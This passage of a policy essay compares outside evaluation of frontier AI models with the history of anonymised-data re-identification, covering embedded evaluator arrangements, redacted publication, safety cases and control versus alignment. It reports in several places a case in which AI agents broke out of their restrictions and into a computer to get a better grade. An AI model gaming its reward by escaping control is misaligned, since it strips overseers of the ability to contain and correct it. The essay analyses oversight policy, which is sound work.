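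El Emam likewise argued that most re-identifications proved only that the data was badly anonymised, and he was right about the GIC file. The equivalent argument is partly right about the Hugging Face incident, which Kapoor and Narayanan think known methods of control would have prevented. But poor security explains how the agents got out, not why they took the opportunity. A developer that fixes the configuration still has agents that will break into a computer to get a better grade.

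In other respects the companies took the incidents seriously. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. That is closer to the NIH's reaction to the attack on pooled DNA than to Netflix's reaction to Narayanan and Shmatikov.

### Who may test, and what they may publish

Sweeney could test the GIC file because she could get a copy of it. Anyone can similarly attack a released AI model, at least through its public interface. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Outsiders can examine training and internal use only if the company gives them access.

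AI companies have begun to give outside evaluators access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* of the risks from AI agents that they used internally. In September 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI promised outside evaluators access like that of employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six METR staff had received it, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and the nonprofit laboratory Transluce. The table shows the terms of three of these arrangements, which differ considerably. The terms come from Anthropic's and OpenAI's announcements, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's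 *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | "Employee-like" | Training, tests and internal use, within set limits | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Company's control over publication | Narrow redactions, no veto | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays | Can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
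| May explain the limits on its work | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report.

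The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most. Transluce will have at least one such model to study, but the public will see only the findings about released models, even though the Hugging Face incident arose before release. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), considers the four organisations credible and the work valuable, but thinks the programme falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised.

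Giving evaluators deeper access doesn't always give the public more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on private data. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, much as outsiders had to trust the court when Sweeney's method was sealed in Illinois. METR was at least able to disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing.

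Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it is too small, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and has close social ties to people at AI companies. METR discloses these ties. Its reviews suggest that it doesn't simply approve whatever Anthropic writes, since it twice judged the company's evidence inadequate and, after the May review, expected Anthropic to revise the report. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR can embarrass Anthropic but can't stop it from training or releasing a model.

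These assessors are in some ways better placed than the people who tested anonymised data. No government is threatening them with prison, as Australia's did to researchers in 2016, and their work is more independent than the assessments IQVIA commissioned from a company in its own group. But a company that wants less scrutiny can narrow the next agreement, whereas GIC couldn't have stopped Sweeney once she had the file.

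### What a favourable assessment earns

Calling data anonymous took it outside privacy law. AI companies gain much less from calling a model safe. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk and should be exempt, but the European Commission decides. Under HIPAA, the hospital or its chosen expert decides whether patient data counts as de-identified.

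Favourable safety assessments are becoming more valuable inside AI companies. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced run of reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and accepts that such arguments are harder to make rigorous for AI. A safety case is similar in form to HIPAA's Expert Determination, in which an expert documents why the risk of re-identification is very small. It is also subject to the same pressure to reach a favourable conclusion, because the company wants to continue training and its own staff write much of the argument.

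Anthropic dropped earlier commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable, a decision that appears in the list of criticisms Mowshowitz reproduces. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Because a bad rating no longer automatically stops anything, Anthropic has less reason to understate risk in its ratings, but a bad rating also protects the public less.

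### Where the comparison is weakest

Netflix told contestants that its data contained nothing that needed to be kept private. AI companies mostly avoid such statements. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (evhub, 2025) considered most current models fairly well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. Anthropic rates its risks as low rather than zero. So a single failure wouldn't refute the companies' claims the way identifying Thelma Arnold refuted what AOL had implied.

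Outsiders can't easily check cautious claims of this kind. Sweeney made the same complaint about HIPAA's standard of "very small" risk. Cotra writes that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control.

Surveys reveal little about how much researchers trust particular techniques. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) found that most of the alignment researchers surveyed did not think the field was on track to solve alignment before AI matched general human abilities. A researcher could hold that view of the whole field and still trust a particular technique too much.

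The companies also publish failures they could have kept quiet. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the filters meant to stop people getting help with chemical or biological weapons. It also described a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic, credits the company for disclosing alarming facts when it didn't have to. Apart from the Census Bureau, few data holders did anything similar. However, Anthropic presumably thought the filters were working during those eleven months.

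A company can also withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, whereas Harvard and MIT couldn't recall the edX file. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that define it), other people can keep copies, as they did with AOL's searches. Withdrawal can't undo what a model has already done. Anthropic's report makes separate arguments for reversible and irreversible threats, and rates its protection against each as "likely" to work.

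The alignment researcher Quintin Pope has a more basic objection to comparing AI safety with security. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), he argued that security is hard because intelligent opponents search for any flaw they can exploit, and that someone training a model doesn't usually face such an opponent. If training works, the model won't try to get around its restrictions. Anonymisation is a security problem, so on this view its history is relevant to the misuse of AI by people, but much less to whether training gives a model the right aims.

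Nicholas Carlini, who helped defeat many of the defences for image classifiers and language models, has drawn a different lesson. In a 2024 talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he said that his field had produced thousands of papers in a decade and made very little progress. Researchers kept overestimating their own defences even though the field's central problem was unusually well defined. Alignment researchers have a vaguer problem, so they may make the same mistake more easily. That risk remains even if Pope is right that there is no attacker, because a weak test also misleads researchers about how a model behaves in ordinary use.

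The Hugging Face incident also counts against Pope's objection. Nobody had sent the agents to attack anything, yet they searched for a way past their restrictions. A strong tendency to pursue a good score was enough to produce this behaviour, without hostile aims.

Narayanan, who worked with Shmatikov to re-identify Netflix subscribers, now writes about AI safety. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), he and Sayash Kapoor argued that nobody can make a model safe by changing the model alone, because safety depends on how people use it. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, so an email provider's filters may be a better place to stop the fraud. Similarly, the safety of an anonymised file depended on what else an attacker knew, which the data holder couldn't find out by inspecting the file.

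If they are right, the lesson from anonymisation is about where to put the protection, and Pope's question of whether a model has good aims matters less. In their 2026 essay they favour spending additional money on control, meaning restrictions that work even if a model is misaligned, rather than on alignment. They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with more capable models if companies invest in it, but they admit they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.
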